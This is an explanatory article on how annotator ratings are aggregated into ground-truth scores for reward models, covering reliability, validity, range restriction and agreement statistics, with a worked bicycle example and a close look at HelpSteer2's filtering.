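# Aggregate preference scores as ground truth for reward models

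## What a preference score is and how it becomes ground truth

A reward model is a program that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, a prediction of how highly people would rate the response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. Developers of AI chat systems also use the scores to remove bad examples from training data or to pick the best of several drafts.

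A reward model learns from judgements made by annotators, usually contractors who work through prompts and responses under written guidelines. Some datasets instead use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to rate or compare responses. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) describes preference data as noisy and often based on such judges. Developers train the reward model on most of the judgements and hold some back to test it. In both training and testing, each judgement serves as the target, the label or score that the model's output should match.

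Machine-learning researchers call a target of this kind the ground truth. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that preference labels are not ground truth in the sense that labels in a mathematical dataset are, because annotators judge under instructions and time pressure, and two reasonable annotators may disagree. The target is usually an aggregate score, which combines several judgements into one number.

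### One prompt, two responses, four annotators

Suppose a user says their bicycle chain slips whenever they pedal hard and asks what to check. Response A is four terse lines: worn chain, worn sprockets, loose cable, bent hanger. Response B is longer, friendlier and easier to follow, but its main advice is to oil the chain, which won't stop the slipping.

An annotator can record an opinion of a model's responses in three formats. A pointwise rating is a number for one response on a fixed scale. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) had annotators rate each response from 0 to 4, independently of the other responses to the same prompt. A pairwise label records which of two responses the annotator judges better, and sometimes by how much. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) offered "slightly better", "better" and "much better" in each direction, plus a way to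 reject both responses as invalid. It left out ties to discourage annotators from avoiding a choice. Aspect ratings give a separate number for each named quality. HelpSteer's annotators rated overall helpfulness, correctness (all the pertinent facts, no errors), coherence (consistent and clear expression), complexity and verbosity.

The formats differ in cost as well. Ten responses to one prompt need ten pointwise ratings, but comparing every pair takes 45 judgements.

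Here are four invented annotators, using three of those aspects and a pairwise choice:

| Annotator | A: helpful | A: correct | A: coherent | B: helpful | B: correct | B: coherent | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | A, slightly |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | A |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | A |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | B |

Annotator 1 rates both responses 3 for helpfulness but still prefers A. These judgments are consistent because an annotator comparing two responses directly can notice a difference smaller than one step on a five-point scale. Annotator 4 disagrees with all the others, perhaps because four terse lines don't give much help to someone who doesn't know what a hanger is.

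### From 24 ratings to one number

Filtering often comes first. A common rule is to keep the three annotators who agree most closely and to discard the example if even those three are far apart. On helpfulness, annotators 1 to 3 are within one point of each other for both responses, so the rule keeps their scores and drops annotator 4's.

The next step is to average each response's ratings across annotators. Response A's averaged scores are 3.33 for helpfulness, 3.67 for correctness and 3.33 for coherence; B's are 2.33, 2.33 and 4.00.

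Then comes the combination over aspects, usually a weighted sum, which gives a composite score. With the weights that Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, a public dataset built by a pipeline much like this one, chose for their own composite, the sum for A is

0.65 × 3.33 + 0.8 × 3.67 + 0.45 × 3.33 = 6.60

and for B it is 5.18. The maximum is 7.60. So 6.60 is now the ground truth for response A, and A leads by 1.42.

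With annotator 4 left in, A falls to 5.85, B rises to 5.59, and the lead shrinks to 0.26. On helpfulness alone, the two responses tie at 2.75. Some pipelines turn ratings into pairwise labels by taking the response with the higher helpfulness score and dropping ties, which would remove the bicycle question from the dataset. A filtering rule applied to one of four annotators therefore decides whether the dataset records a clear win, a narrow win or nothing. The 6.60 alone doesn't show that the annotators disagreed.

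Finally, a dataset pools the scores from thousands of prompts in a single column. Suppose the next prompt asks how to boil an egg and has two good responses, C and D. Every annotator gives full marks, except that one takes a point off C for coherence and one takes a point off D for correctness. The composites are 7.45 for C and 7.33 for D. Both egg answers now rank above both bicycle answers, perhaps only because boiling an egg is an easier subject. Any statistic computed over the whole column therefore mixes differences among responses to the same prompt with differences between prompts.

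### What the reward model learns to predict

Developers typically build a reward model by adding a new final layer to an existing language model. This layer converts the model's internal state at the end of the response into a number. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training general-purpose reasoning models, describes a reward model built this way from an open model with 72 billion parameters. Its developers treat the output as a proxy for the response's quality. What the number means depends on the training objective, and two objectives are standard.

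Regression takes the rating itself as its target. If s is the target score for response y to prompt x, and r(x, y) is the model's output, the loss is the squared error:

loss = (r(x, y) − s)²

A model that outputs 5.40 for response A, against a target of 6.60, has a loss of 1.44. Training adjusts the model to make the average loss small. The model can also score each aspect separately, with the weighted sum computed afterwards. In either case, the model learns the annotators' scale, so a 7 for an answer about bicycles is meant to represent the same quality as a 7 for one about eggs.

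The other objective is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952. Its target is a pairwise label, which may come straight from annotators or from whichever response has the higher rating. The model turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotators' choice. If they chose A, the loss is 0.13 when the model scores A higher by 2, 0.69 when it scores them equally, and 1.31 when it scores B higher by 1. Training therefore changes the model's scores most on pairs it ranks wrongly and very little on pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

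This objective leaves out two things. One is the strength of the preference, since the basic loss is the same whether A was slightly better or much better. Some variants include it. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, for example, also tried multiplying the loss by the strength, so that a "much better" counts three times as much as a "slightly better".

The other loss is any common scale across prompts. Add a constant to the scores of every response to one prompt, and a different constant for the next prompt, and nothing changes, because

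(r_A + c) − (r_B + c) = r_A − r_B

The data cannot determine these constants, so training leaves them more or less arbitrary. Wang and colleagues note in HelpSteer2 that a response that scores 4 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response that scores 2 on another. A developer can use Bradley-Terry scores to choose among answers to the bicycle question, but not to discard every answer in a dataset that falls below some fixed score.

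*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the whole procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, and adds that the model is not meant as a claim that human values are literally scalar or logistic. The model is popular because it yields a simple loss.

### Validity and reliability

Helpfulness is what social scientists call a construct, a theoretical quantity that researchers have to infer from something they can observe, such as the number an annotator picks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts constructs with a person's height, which can be measured directly. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) ask whether such a measurement can be repeated and whether it is right.

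A bathroom scale shows the difference between reliability and validity. If you step on it three times in a minute and it reads 70, 74 and 67 kilograms, it is unreliable. If it reads 73 every time and you weigh 70, it is reliable but wrong. Even a perfectly accurate scale is a poor measure of fitness. The psychology textbook chapter *Reliability and Validity of Measurement* gives the extreme example of someone who tries to measure self-esteem by holding a ruler to people's index fingers. The readings would hardly vary from day to day, but they would have nothing to do with self-esteem.

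Reliability has an exact definition. It is the share of a score's variance that is not measurement error:

reliability = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

Suppose the weights of the people who use a scale have a standard deviation of 10 kilograms, and the scale's errors have a standard deviation of 2 kilograms. The scale's reliability is the share of the variance in its readings that comes from real differences in weight, which here is 100 / (100 + 4), or 0.96. This share also depends on who uses the scale, and it would be much lower among jockeys who all weigh nearly the same.

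Validity is the extent to which a score measures the construct it is meant to represent. It has no equally simple formula, and Jacobs and Wallach stress that it is always a matter of degree. It also depends on how the score is used. A person's weight in kilograms is valid for calculating a dose of medicine, but much less so for judging fitness.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on LLM judges, links random error to lower reliability and systematic error to lower validity. Averaging many scores reduces random error but leaves systematic error in place. Jacobs and Wallach write a single measurement of someone's height as the true height plus an error. If the errors centre on zero, the average of many measurements approaches the true height. But if the heights come from dating profiles, where people tend to add a little, the average will be too high even with a thousand profiles.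 Similarly, if annotators share a liking for long, friendly answers, adding more annotators with the same preference does not remove the bias from the average score.

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) sets out the unstated assumptions of the usual pipeline: each person has a preference about the response, the annotation task captures it, and aggregation recovers the true signal when annotators disagree. Any of these can be false. "Helpful" might mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third, so that one label covers three constructs. Annotator 4 may have been careless about the bicycle, or may have reliably rated a different quality from the other three. We can't tell which from the ratings alone, and the filter removes annotator 4 in either case.

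### How developers test a reward model

The most common check is pairwise accuracy, the share of labelled pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. Guessing gets 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a public test of reward models, mostly uses a harder version in which the model must score one correct response above three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25%. It separately handles questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, because the model should not strongly prefer one right answer over another.

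When the target is a rating, developers can compute the correlation between the model's scores and the ratings. The correlation ranges from −1 to 1 and doesn't depend on the units of either. Prediction error, usually the mean of the squared differences, does depend on units, so it makes sense for a regression model but not for a Bradley-Terry model, whose scores have no fixed scale.

Best-of-n selection tests a reward model by using it to choose responses. A language model writes n responses to one prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the highest-scoring one is selected. A separate evaluation then measures the quality of the selected responses. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), for instance, uses n = 16. The result depends only on which response scores highest, so mistakes in ordering the other 15 don't affect it.

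These checks can give opposite verdicts on the same reward model. Suppose that one trained by regression on the composite scores above produces the following:

| Response | Target | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| A (bicycle) | 6.60 | 5.40 |
| B (bicycle) | 5.18 | 5.60 |
| C (egg) | 7.45 | 7.20 |
| D (egg) | 7.33 | 7.40 |

The correlation is 0.78 and the root mean squared error is about 0.65 points, which looks respectable on a scale that runs to 7.60. But pairwise accuracy is zero, so in best-of-2 selection the model would pick the lower-rated response both times. This reward model might be good enough for a developer who wanted to find out which topics a chat system handles badly, but one who wanted to choose between drafts would do better picking at random.

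But the two wrong rankings should not count equally. On the bicycle question, the target scores for A and B differ by 1.42 points, and the three remaining annotators all chose A. On the egg question, the gap is only 0.12 and comes entirely from the weights. One annotator marked C down for coherence, and one marked D down by the same amount for correctness, which has a larger weight. Marking the model wrong for preferring D penalizes it for missing a distinction the annotators barely made. A test with a larger share of such pairs reveals less about the model.

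The same aggregate scores can be a fair target for telling strong topics from weak ones and a poor target for choosing between two good answers, so each use needs its own evidence that the scores are fit for it.

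## What a target with little variance does to a test

A test made mostly of pairs like the two egg answers, whose target scores differ by 0.12 points, would make almost any reward model look poor. Psychologists worked out why more than a century ago while correlating mental tests that measured people badly, and their formulas apply to reward models with little change. With a few extra measurements, a developer can use them to estimate how much of a low result is due to the model.

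### Error in the ratings

Suppose each observed score s is the response's true quality t plus a random error e:

s = t + e

If the errors have nothing to do with true quality, the two variances add up, and reliability is the variance of t divided by the variance of s. Now correlate a reward model's scores with s. A correlation is a covariance (how far two quantities rise and fall together) divided by both standard deviations. Random errors leave the covariance as it was but make the target's standard deviation larger, so the correlation shrinks:

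observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Statisticians call this loss attenuation. The idea dates to Spearman's *The Proof and Measurement of Association between two things* (1904). The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* derives it by assuming that the true values are correlated with each other and that the errors are not correlated with anything. That derivation allows for errors in both quantities, but in a test of a reward model, only the target's errors belong in the formula, because the developer wants to measure the model's own errors.

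Suppose the true quality of a set of responses has a standard deviation of 1.0 and annotators' errors have a standard deviation of 0.7. The reliability of the ratings is then 1 / 1.49, or 0.67, and its square root, 0.82, is the correlation a perfect reward model would have with the ratings. A model that correlates at 0.80 with true quality would correlate at about 0.66 with the ratings. Testing on more responses makes the estimate of 0.66 more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 0.80.

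Spearman (1910) complained that a correlation has little scientific value if it depends as much on how well someone measured two things as on the things themselves. His remedy was to divide the observed correlation by the square root of the reliability, which here gives back 0.80. Schumacker notes in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* that the correction doesn't improve the measurements or their predictive power, and that nobody should compare a corrected figure with an uncorrected one. The correction also needs a good estimate of reliability, since too low an estimate can push the corrected correlation above 1. It does help distinguish a correlation that is low because of measurement error from one that is low because there is no relationship.

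### A narrow range of quality

With the same model and annotators, reliability falls to 0.16 / 0.65, or about 0.25, when the responses are more alike and the standard deviation of true quality is 0.4. It falls because true quality varies less while the error variance stays at 0.49.

The model's correlation with true quality falls too, for much the same reason. Scale the model's outputs so that their variance in the wide set is 1. A share r² of that variance follows true quality, and the remaining 1 − r² is the model's own error. If the standard deviation of true quality shrinks to a fraction u of what it was, the first part becomes r²u² and the second stays put. The new correlation is the square root of the part that follows true quality divided by the total:

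r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If the correlation across the full range is r = 0.80 and the restricted standard deviation is u = 0.4 times the full one, the range restriction formula gives 0.32 / 0.68, or 0.47. A reliability of 0.25 then attenuates this by a factor of √0.25, so the observed correlation is 0.24.

| | Wide set | Narrow set |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of true quality | 1.0 | 0.4 |
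| Reliability of the ratings | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Model's correlation with true quality | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Model's correlation with the ratings | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| Squared error of the model | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Squared error of a constant guess | 1.49 | 0.65 |

The last two rows assume that both sets have the same average quality and that regression on the wide set fixed the scale of the model's outputs. The model looks better on the narrow set by squared error, but its correlation is far lower, and a program that ignores the response and always outputs the average rating has a lower squared error. A developer who reports only one of these measures on a narrow set could praise a useless model for its low squared error or reject a decent one for its low correlation.

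How much of the fall from 0.66 to 0.23 is misleading depends on what the model is for. If a developer will use it on responses as varied as the wide set, 0.23 badly understates its correlation with true quality. If the developer will use it to choose between near-equal drafts, the range of quality will be narrow in use too, and the model's correlation with true quality will be 0.47. Only the drop from 0.47 to 0.23 is then misleading, because that part comes from the labels.

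The formulas also require conditions that rating data often don't meet. The model's scores must have a linear relationship with true quality, with the same scatter at every level, and annotator errors must be unrelated to both quality and the model's mistakes. A scale that ends at 4 makes errors depend on quality, because annotators can err only downwards on a response that deserves a 4.

The correlation also depends on how the range became narrow. In the example, the responses really are more alike, and the model's correlation is 0.23. Suppose instead that the developer starts from the wide set and discards responses with extreme ratings until the ratings have the same variance of 0.65. If everything follows a bell curve, the same model's correlation falls only to about 0.50, because discarding extreme ratings removes many of the largest annotator errors along with the extreme responses.

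### Closely matched translation systems

Researchers who evaluate machine translation faced this problem before reward models became common. Their automatic metrics score translations and are supposed to agree with human ratings, which is nearly what a reward model does. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that the two fields repeat each other's mistakes because they seldom read each other's work.

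Every year the Conference on Machine Translation collects output from competing systems, averages the human ratings for each system and correlates those averages with scores from automatic metrics. In 2019 the leading metrics reached correlations as high as 0.9 over all the systems. When the organisers kept only the four best systems, the correlation dropped towards zero or below in seven of 18 language pairs. The metrics seemed able to recognise bad translations but not to tell good ones apart.

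Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, doubted that high translation quality caused the fall in correlation. If it had, the correlation should have fallen most for the four language pairs whose best systems came close to human translators. It did fall for German–English and English–German, but it held steady for English–Russian and rose for English–Chinese. It also fell for English–Kazakh, where even the best systems were far from human quality. They suggest that the top systems may have been too close together. If the differences between the systems' average human scores could be due to chance, so could any correlation with those averages.

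Four systems are also too few to give a stable correlation. When Mathur and colleagues moved a window of four systems down the German–English ranking, the correlation for BLEU, an old metric that counts word sequences shared with a reference translation, was −1 for the top four and 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth. This instability weakens both the original finding and any simple explanation based on range restriction.

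Their clearest result concerns the opposite case, where a few extreme systems make the range very wide. English–German had 22 systems, two of them outliers. YiSi-2, a metric that compares a translation directly with the source text, correlated with the human ratings at 0.92 over all 22 systems but at −0.01 without the outliers. Its low score for one very bad system was enough to produce the high correlation. An outlier can also lower a correlation. For Gujarati–English, where most metrics scored an outlier too highly, removing it raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97.

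Studies of other kinds of text generation show a similar pattern, with some exceptions. *Human Judgement as a Compass to Navigate Automatic Metrics for Formality Transfer* (2022), which evaluates programs that make informal sentences formal, found that correlations fell among both the best and the worst systems. That fits a narrow range better than a special difficulty with good text. *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (2022) found a less consistent pattern in story generation. On most criteria, correlations worsened as the researchers removed weaker systems, then partly recovered when only a few close competitors remained. On one criterion, they rose throughout. Some of this is probably noise, since there were at most ten systems.

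*Beyond Correlation* (2024) avoids part of that difficulty by dividing rated speech and multimedia data into two or four quality bands. Within the bands, the usual correlations differed significantly from their values on the whole dataset.

This matters in practice because researchers mostly compare systems of similar quality. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) looked only at pairs of summarization systems separated by the small score differences common in practice. For these pairs, their best estimate of the correlation between human judgements and ROUGE, a standard metric based on word overlap, was near zero. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) concludes that a high correlation usually reflects an ability to separate systems with large performance gaps. Likewise,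 if a reward model's reported correlation comes from a mixture of excellent and terrible responses, it may show only that the model can tell the two apart.

### A ceiling for pairs

Noisy labels limit pairwise accuracy in the same way as correlation, even though pairwise accuracy has no standard deviation in its formula. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) points out that no metric can score perfectly against noisy human labels, whether the test uses correlations or pairwise predictions.

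Let q be the share of pairs whose label matches the true order, and a the share that the model orders correctly. The model agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent,

measured accuracy = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

With q = 0.75, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 0.675 + 0.025, or 70%. A perfect model scores 75%. Guessing scores 50%, so every model better than guessing scores between 50% and 75%, and a 5-point gap on the test corresponds to a 10-point gap in true accuracy.

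A model can score above the estimated ceiling if its errors aren't independent of the annotators' errors. Suppose the model gets 10% of pairs wrong, and the annotators got all of those pairs wrong too, perhaps because both favour longer answers. The model then agrees with the annotators on 85% of pairs, 10 points more than a perfect model would. If it instead errs only where the annotators were right, it scores 65%. A score above the estimated ceiling may therefore mean that the model has learned the annotators' bias.

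Even without a shared bias, the errors of annotators and models are only approximately independent, because both make most of their mistakes on close pairs. If all the quantities in the earlier example follow a bell curve, the labels match the true order in 81% of random pairs from the wide set, and the model matches it in 80%. The independence formula predicts that the labels and the model agree on 68% of pairs, but they would actually agree on 73%. For the narrow set, label accuracy drops to 67% and agreement to 58%, even though the model and the annotators are the same.

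Gehrmann discusses a multilingual reward-model benchmark with this structure. Its developers split translation pairs into easy ones, where the two human scores are far apart, and hard ones, where they are close. Models are nearly perfect on the easy pairs, but the best results he reports on the hard ones range from 69% to 86%, depending on the languages. The developers took the drop as a sign that models need more sophisticated mechanisms. It could also come from the labels, because a small gap between two human scores is more likely to be due to chance than a large one.

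Gehrmann's experiment helps separate these explanations. He ran a three-year-old translation metric with 550 million parameters, tiny by current standards, on the hard pairs. For English to Chinese it scored 86%, while the two language models he compared it with scored 79% and 80%. Unless the metric shares a bias with the annotators, those two models had not reached the ceiling. For German to English, where the best score was 71%, it is unclear whether the remaining 29% is model error or label error.

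### How the variance gets lost

The remedy for a target with little variance depends on the cause, even though the same variance formulas apply in every case. The simplest cause is that the responses are alike. If one language model writes several answers about how to boil an egg, they may differ only in wording, and the target then has little variance because there is little difference in quality to measure.

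A second possibility is that the responses differ but the annotators use only the top of the scale. If the guidelines don't explain what separates a 3 from a 4, most competent answers will get a 4. This can look like excellent agreement. If two annotators rate the same 100 responses, and each gives a 3 to a different five and a 4 to the rest, they agree on 90% of the responses, but their ratings correlate at −0.05.

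Aggregation can also remove differences that the annotators did record. For a weighted sum of aspect ratings x₁, x₂ and so on, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on, the variance is

Var(Σ wᵢxᵢ) = Σ wᵢ² Var(xᵢ) + 2 Σ wᵢwⱼ Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where the last sum runs over every pair of different aspects. When aspects rise and fall together, the covariances are positive and the composite score varies more. When one aspect tends to be high where another is low, they are negative and the aspects cancel out.

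*WorldReasonBench* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a test of video generators, combines three ratings from 1 to 5 into a composite score, weighting reasoning quality at 0.4 and temporal consistency and visual aesthetics at 0.3 each. A smooth, attractive video that gets the physics wrong might receive 2, 4 and 4, while a jerky, ugly one that gets the physics right might receive 5, 2 and 2. Both have a composite score of 3.2. If each rating has a variance of 1, the composite has a variance of 0.34 when the ratings are uncorrelated and 0.84 when each pair correlates at 0.75. The variance is only 0.19 when reasoning correlates at −0.5 with the other two ratings and they correlate at 0.5 with each other.

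Cancellation was probably not the main problem in that benchmark, though. When an LLM judge rated the videos on all three aspects at once, its reasoning scores correlated at 0.77 with its consistency scores and at 0.74 with its aesthetics scores. Wu and colleagues suspect that human annotators also give a video lower aesthetics scores when its reasoning fails.

Annotators' ratings can cancel out in the same way. Ratings of 0 and 4 have the same average as ratings of 2 and 2, so a response that divides people gets the same score as one that everybody finds mediocre. If many responses in a dataset divide people, the averaged scores will bunch in the middle even though the individual ratings cover the whole scale.

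### What averaging repairs

The average of k independent errors has 1/k of the variance of one. If a single rating has reliability R, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average:

R_k = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

In the narrow set above, one rating has a reliability of 0.25, and the average of six has a reliability of 0.66, about the same as a single rating in the wide set. Using the average raises the model's observed correlation from 0.23 to 0.38. Adding more annotators can't raise it above 0.47, because averaging removes the annotators' errors but not the model's.

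Wu and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.744 and an ICC(2,k) of 0.936 for their composite scores. Alpha measures agreement between individual ratings, while ICC(2,k) is higher because it measures the reliability of their average. If alpha is treated as the reliability of one rating, which is only roughly right, the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.936 for an average of about five ratings per video. The protocol guaranteed two ratings per video, and at least four where the first ones were far apart. Two ratings would give 0.85 on the same rough calculation, so 0.936 may be optimistic for videos whose first ratings were close. Comparing one dataset's alpha with another's ICC(2,k) is therefore a misleading way to judge which has the better annotators.

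Both figures also depend partly on how much the videos varied in quality. The videos came from 11 generators whose average composite scores ranged from 1.2 to 3.8. If the true quality of the videos had half the standard deviation and the annotators were just as accurate, the reliability of the average would fall from 0.936 to about 0.78.

The benchmark's LLM judge had trouble with pairs whose composite scores were close. It agreed with the human preference in 89.1% of pairs whose composites differed by more than 1.5 points, but in only 47.5% of pairs that differed by 0.5 or less. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean the judge did worse than chance, because Wu and colleagues label gaps under 0.1 as ties, and the judge called fewer ties than the annotators did. The researchers also deliberately made the test harder by keeping every pair with a gap of up to 1.5 but only 35% of those between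 2 and 3 and 15% of those above 3. Overall accuracy depends heavily on this choice, so it means little without the breakdown by gap.

High reliability still doesn't establish validity. Suppose annotators share a liking for long answers, so that each rating is the sum of true helpfulness, a bonus for length and random error, which are uncorrelated and have variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The bonus is the same for every annotator, so it counts as signal when they are compared with each other. One rating has a reliability of 0.50, and the average of ten has a reliability of 0.91. But the average of ten correlates with helpfulness at only 0.67, and averaging a million ratings would raise that only to 0.71. A reward model that has learned to reward length would score very well against this target.

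### Telling the causes apart

Three kinds of evidence can help a developer find out why scores are bunched together. These are the distribution of the raw ratings, a second round of ratings for the same responses, and ratings of responses deliberately made worse.

| Cause | Raw ratings | Second round | Degraded copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses are alike | Bunched anywhere on the scale | Ranking changes | Clearly lower scores |
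| Scale used near its top | Piled on the top values | Top values again | Nearly the same scores as the originals |
| Aspects offset each other | Aspects vary, composite doesn't | Same aspect differences return | Lower on the damaged aspect |
| Annotators cancel out | Split between high and low | Each annotator repeats their own view | Lower from those who value what was damaged |

A developer who has kept the individual ratings can report the distribution without collecting new ones, but can't recover it from a dataset that contains only the final composites. A second round of ratings can also be used to estimate reliability. If a new group of annotators rates the same responses, the correlation between the two rounds estimates the reliability. The square root of the reliability is the highest correlation with one round's ratings that a model can be expected to reach without sharing the annotators'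 errors. Having the same people rate twice helps to distinguish carelessness from settled disagreement, though some may remember their first ratings.

The most direct way to check the scale is to have annotators rate deliberately damaged answers. Researchers could copy 50 answers, introduce a factual error into each copy, and mix the copies in with the other responses. If the originals average 3.9 out of 4 and the damaged copies 3.8, the ratings don't reflect correctness. If the copies average 2.5, annotators can see the difference, and the originals may be about equally good. The damaged copies should be left out of the reward model's reported correlation, because they would inflate it as one terrible translation system inflated YiSi-2's.

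*CogEvol* (2026), a report on models that generate slides and interactive web pages for teaching, describes an LLM judge whose scores were crowded near the top of the scale. The developers used these scores as part of a reward and diagnosed the problem from their distribution. On 500 pages from one model, the judge gave an average of 4.88 out of 5 for scientific correctness and the maximum to 91% of pages. After the developers rewrote the judge's prompts to describe an ordinary page and a good page, the average fell to 3.54 and only 3% of pages got the maximum.

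The developers also compared the judge's scores with human ratings of 128 pages, since lower scores alone would not show an improvement if every page simply lost a point and the ranking stayed the same. The rank correlation rose from 0.672 under the old prompts to 0.741 under the new ones, which suggests that the judge had begun to distinguish pages it used to score alike. The gain may be somewhat overstated, because the developers used the same measure to choose between versions of the prompt. The 128 pages also came from both a small, weak model and a much larger one, a range of quality wide enough to raise the correlation under either set of prompts.

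The same project also had trouble with responses that were too alike. Its training method scores eight responses to a prompt and reinforces those that beat the group's average. At one point the developers drew all the training prompts for slides from a single source with a uniform style. The eight responses then got nearly identical scores, which left almost nothing to reinforce, and within 200 steps the model was worse than at the start of this training stage. The developers fixed this by bringing back prompts in several styles.

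## What goes into a combined score

Public rating datasets show these causes in practice because their developers describe which ratings they collected and which they discarded. The best documented is HelpSteer2, which NVIDIA researchers released in June 2024 and whose weights produced the bicycle scores. The models that wrote its responses are now several generations old, so its averages don't describe current models, but developers still combine ratings in much the same way.

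### How NVIDIA collected the ratings

For the first HelpSteer, in 2023, Wang and colleagues gathered 10,459 prompts and had one 43-billion-parameter model write four responses to each. About 200 contractors in the United States rated the responses after a training course that ended with a test on 35 samples. Only one annotator rated each response, so nobody can calculate how well the annotators agreed.

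Wang and colleagues changed nearly all of this for HelpSteer2. Over 95% of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people post their ChatGPT conversations. Each prompt had two responses from different sources: NVIDIA models with 8 to 340 billion parameters, the open model Mixtral, or human writers. About 1,000 annotators rated the same five aspects as before, from 0 to 4. They rated the two responses one after the other so that the scores would reflect a large difference in quality.

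At least three annotators rated every response. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points, two more annotators rated it. Each response had 3.41 annotators on average, which implies that about a fifth of the responses needed the extra two. The developers then kept only the annotations from the three annotators who agreed most closely. The annotation company also reviewed every annotation at least twice and removed annotators who often disagreed with the rest. Finally, the developers dropped a prompt and both its responses if the remaining helpfulness ratings of either response still differed by more than 2 points, which removed about 10% of the samples. The final dataset has 21,362 responses to 10,681 prompts and excludes about half of all the annotations.

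### What raised the agreement

Agreement rose on every aspect along the way:

| Aspect | First ratings | Gain from improvements | After improvements | Gain from last filter | After last filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | +0.241 | 0.706 | +0.085 | 0.791 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | +0.243 | 0.715 | +0.078 | 0.793 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | +0.218 | 0.387 | +0.041 | 0.428 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | +0.123 | 0.416 | +0.011 | 0.427 |
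| Verbosity | 0.342 | +0.194 | 0.536 | +0.012 | 0.548 |

These figures are Cohen's kappa with quadratic weights, which compares the disagreement between two annotators of the same response with the disagreement chance would produce:

kappa = 1 − (mean squared difference between annotators) / (mean squared difference expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Because the differences are squared, a gap of 4 points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of 1.

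Selection alone can produce a very high kappa, even if annotators never read the response and flip a coin to score it, giving 0 for heads and 4 for tails. The first three annotators agree a quarter of the time. Otherwise their scores are 4 points apart, so two more annotators join, and at least three of the five scores must match. If the developer keeps those three, kappa is 1.

HelpSteer2's annotators did much better than chance, but selection could still account for most of the first rise in kappa for helpfulness, from 0.465 to 0.706. Suppose single ratings had a standard deviation of 1.3. The mean squared difference between two annotators' ratings of the same response would be 3.38 by chance, and a kappa of 0.465 puts the actual figure at 1.81. Three ratings that span 3 points or more, such as 0, 1 and 3, have a mean squared difference of at least 4.67. If a fifth of the responses had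 such ratings, they contributed at least 0.93 of the 1.81. Removing them lowers the mean squared difference to at most 1.09 and raises kappa to at least 0.68, without any annotator understanding the task better. Replacing the outlying ratings, as the developers usually did, has a similar effect if the three they keep are about as close as those for other responses.

Clearer guidelines can also raise kappa, because even careful annotators will disagree if they read an instruction differently. During the project, Wang and colleagues worked out with the annotation company whether coherence ratings should take earlier turns of a conversation into account, and how to rate helpfulness when the prompt is unclear.

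The other aspects offer a rough way to tell the two effects apart. The last filter was pure selection, based only on helpfulness. It raised kappa by 0.085 for helpfulness and 0.078 for correctness, but by only about 0.01 for complexity and verbosity. In the earlier stage, kappa had risen by 0.12 for complexity and 0.19 for verbosity, and had more than doubled for coherence. If the developers also chose the closest three annotators by their helpfulness ratings, that choice could hardly have produced these gains. Some of the improvement was therefore probably real, although it could have come from removing careless annotators as well as from better guidelines. To separate these two causes, a developer would need new annotators to rate the same responses under the old and new guidelines, keeping all the ratings.

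Filtering annotators affects the ceiling that a developer sets for a reward model's correlation with the average rating. If kappa is roughly the reliability of one rating, a kappa of 0.791 gives an average of three ratings a reliability of 0.92, and a perfect model would correlate with that average at 0.96. With a kappa of 0.465, the reliability is 0.72 and the ceiling is 0.85. The higher figures reflect agreement among the annotators who remained after filtering. Three new, unfiltered annotators would probably agree with them less.

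### Which ratings vary

| Aspect | Mean, HelpSteer | Mean, HelpSteer2 | SD, HelpSteer | SD, HelpSteer2 | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.79 | 2.87 | 0.98 | 1.27 | – | – |
| Correctness | 2.84 | 2.96 | 0.99 | 1.27 | 0.853 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 3.30 | 3.64 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.635 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 1.44 | 1.70 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.236 | 0.181 |
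| Verbosity | 1.53 | 2.00 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.256 | 0.060 |

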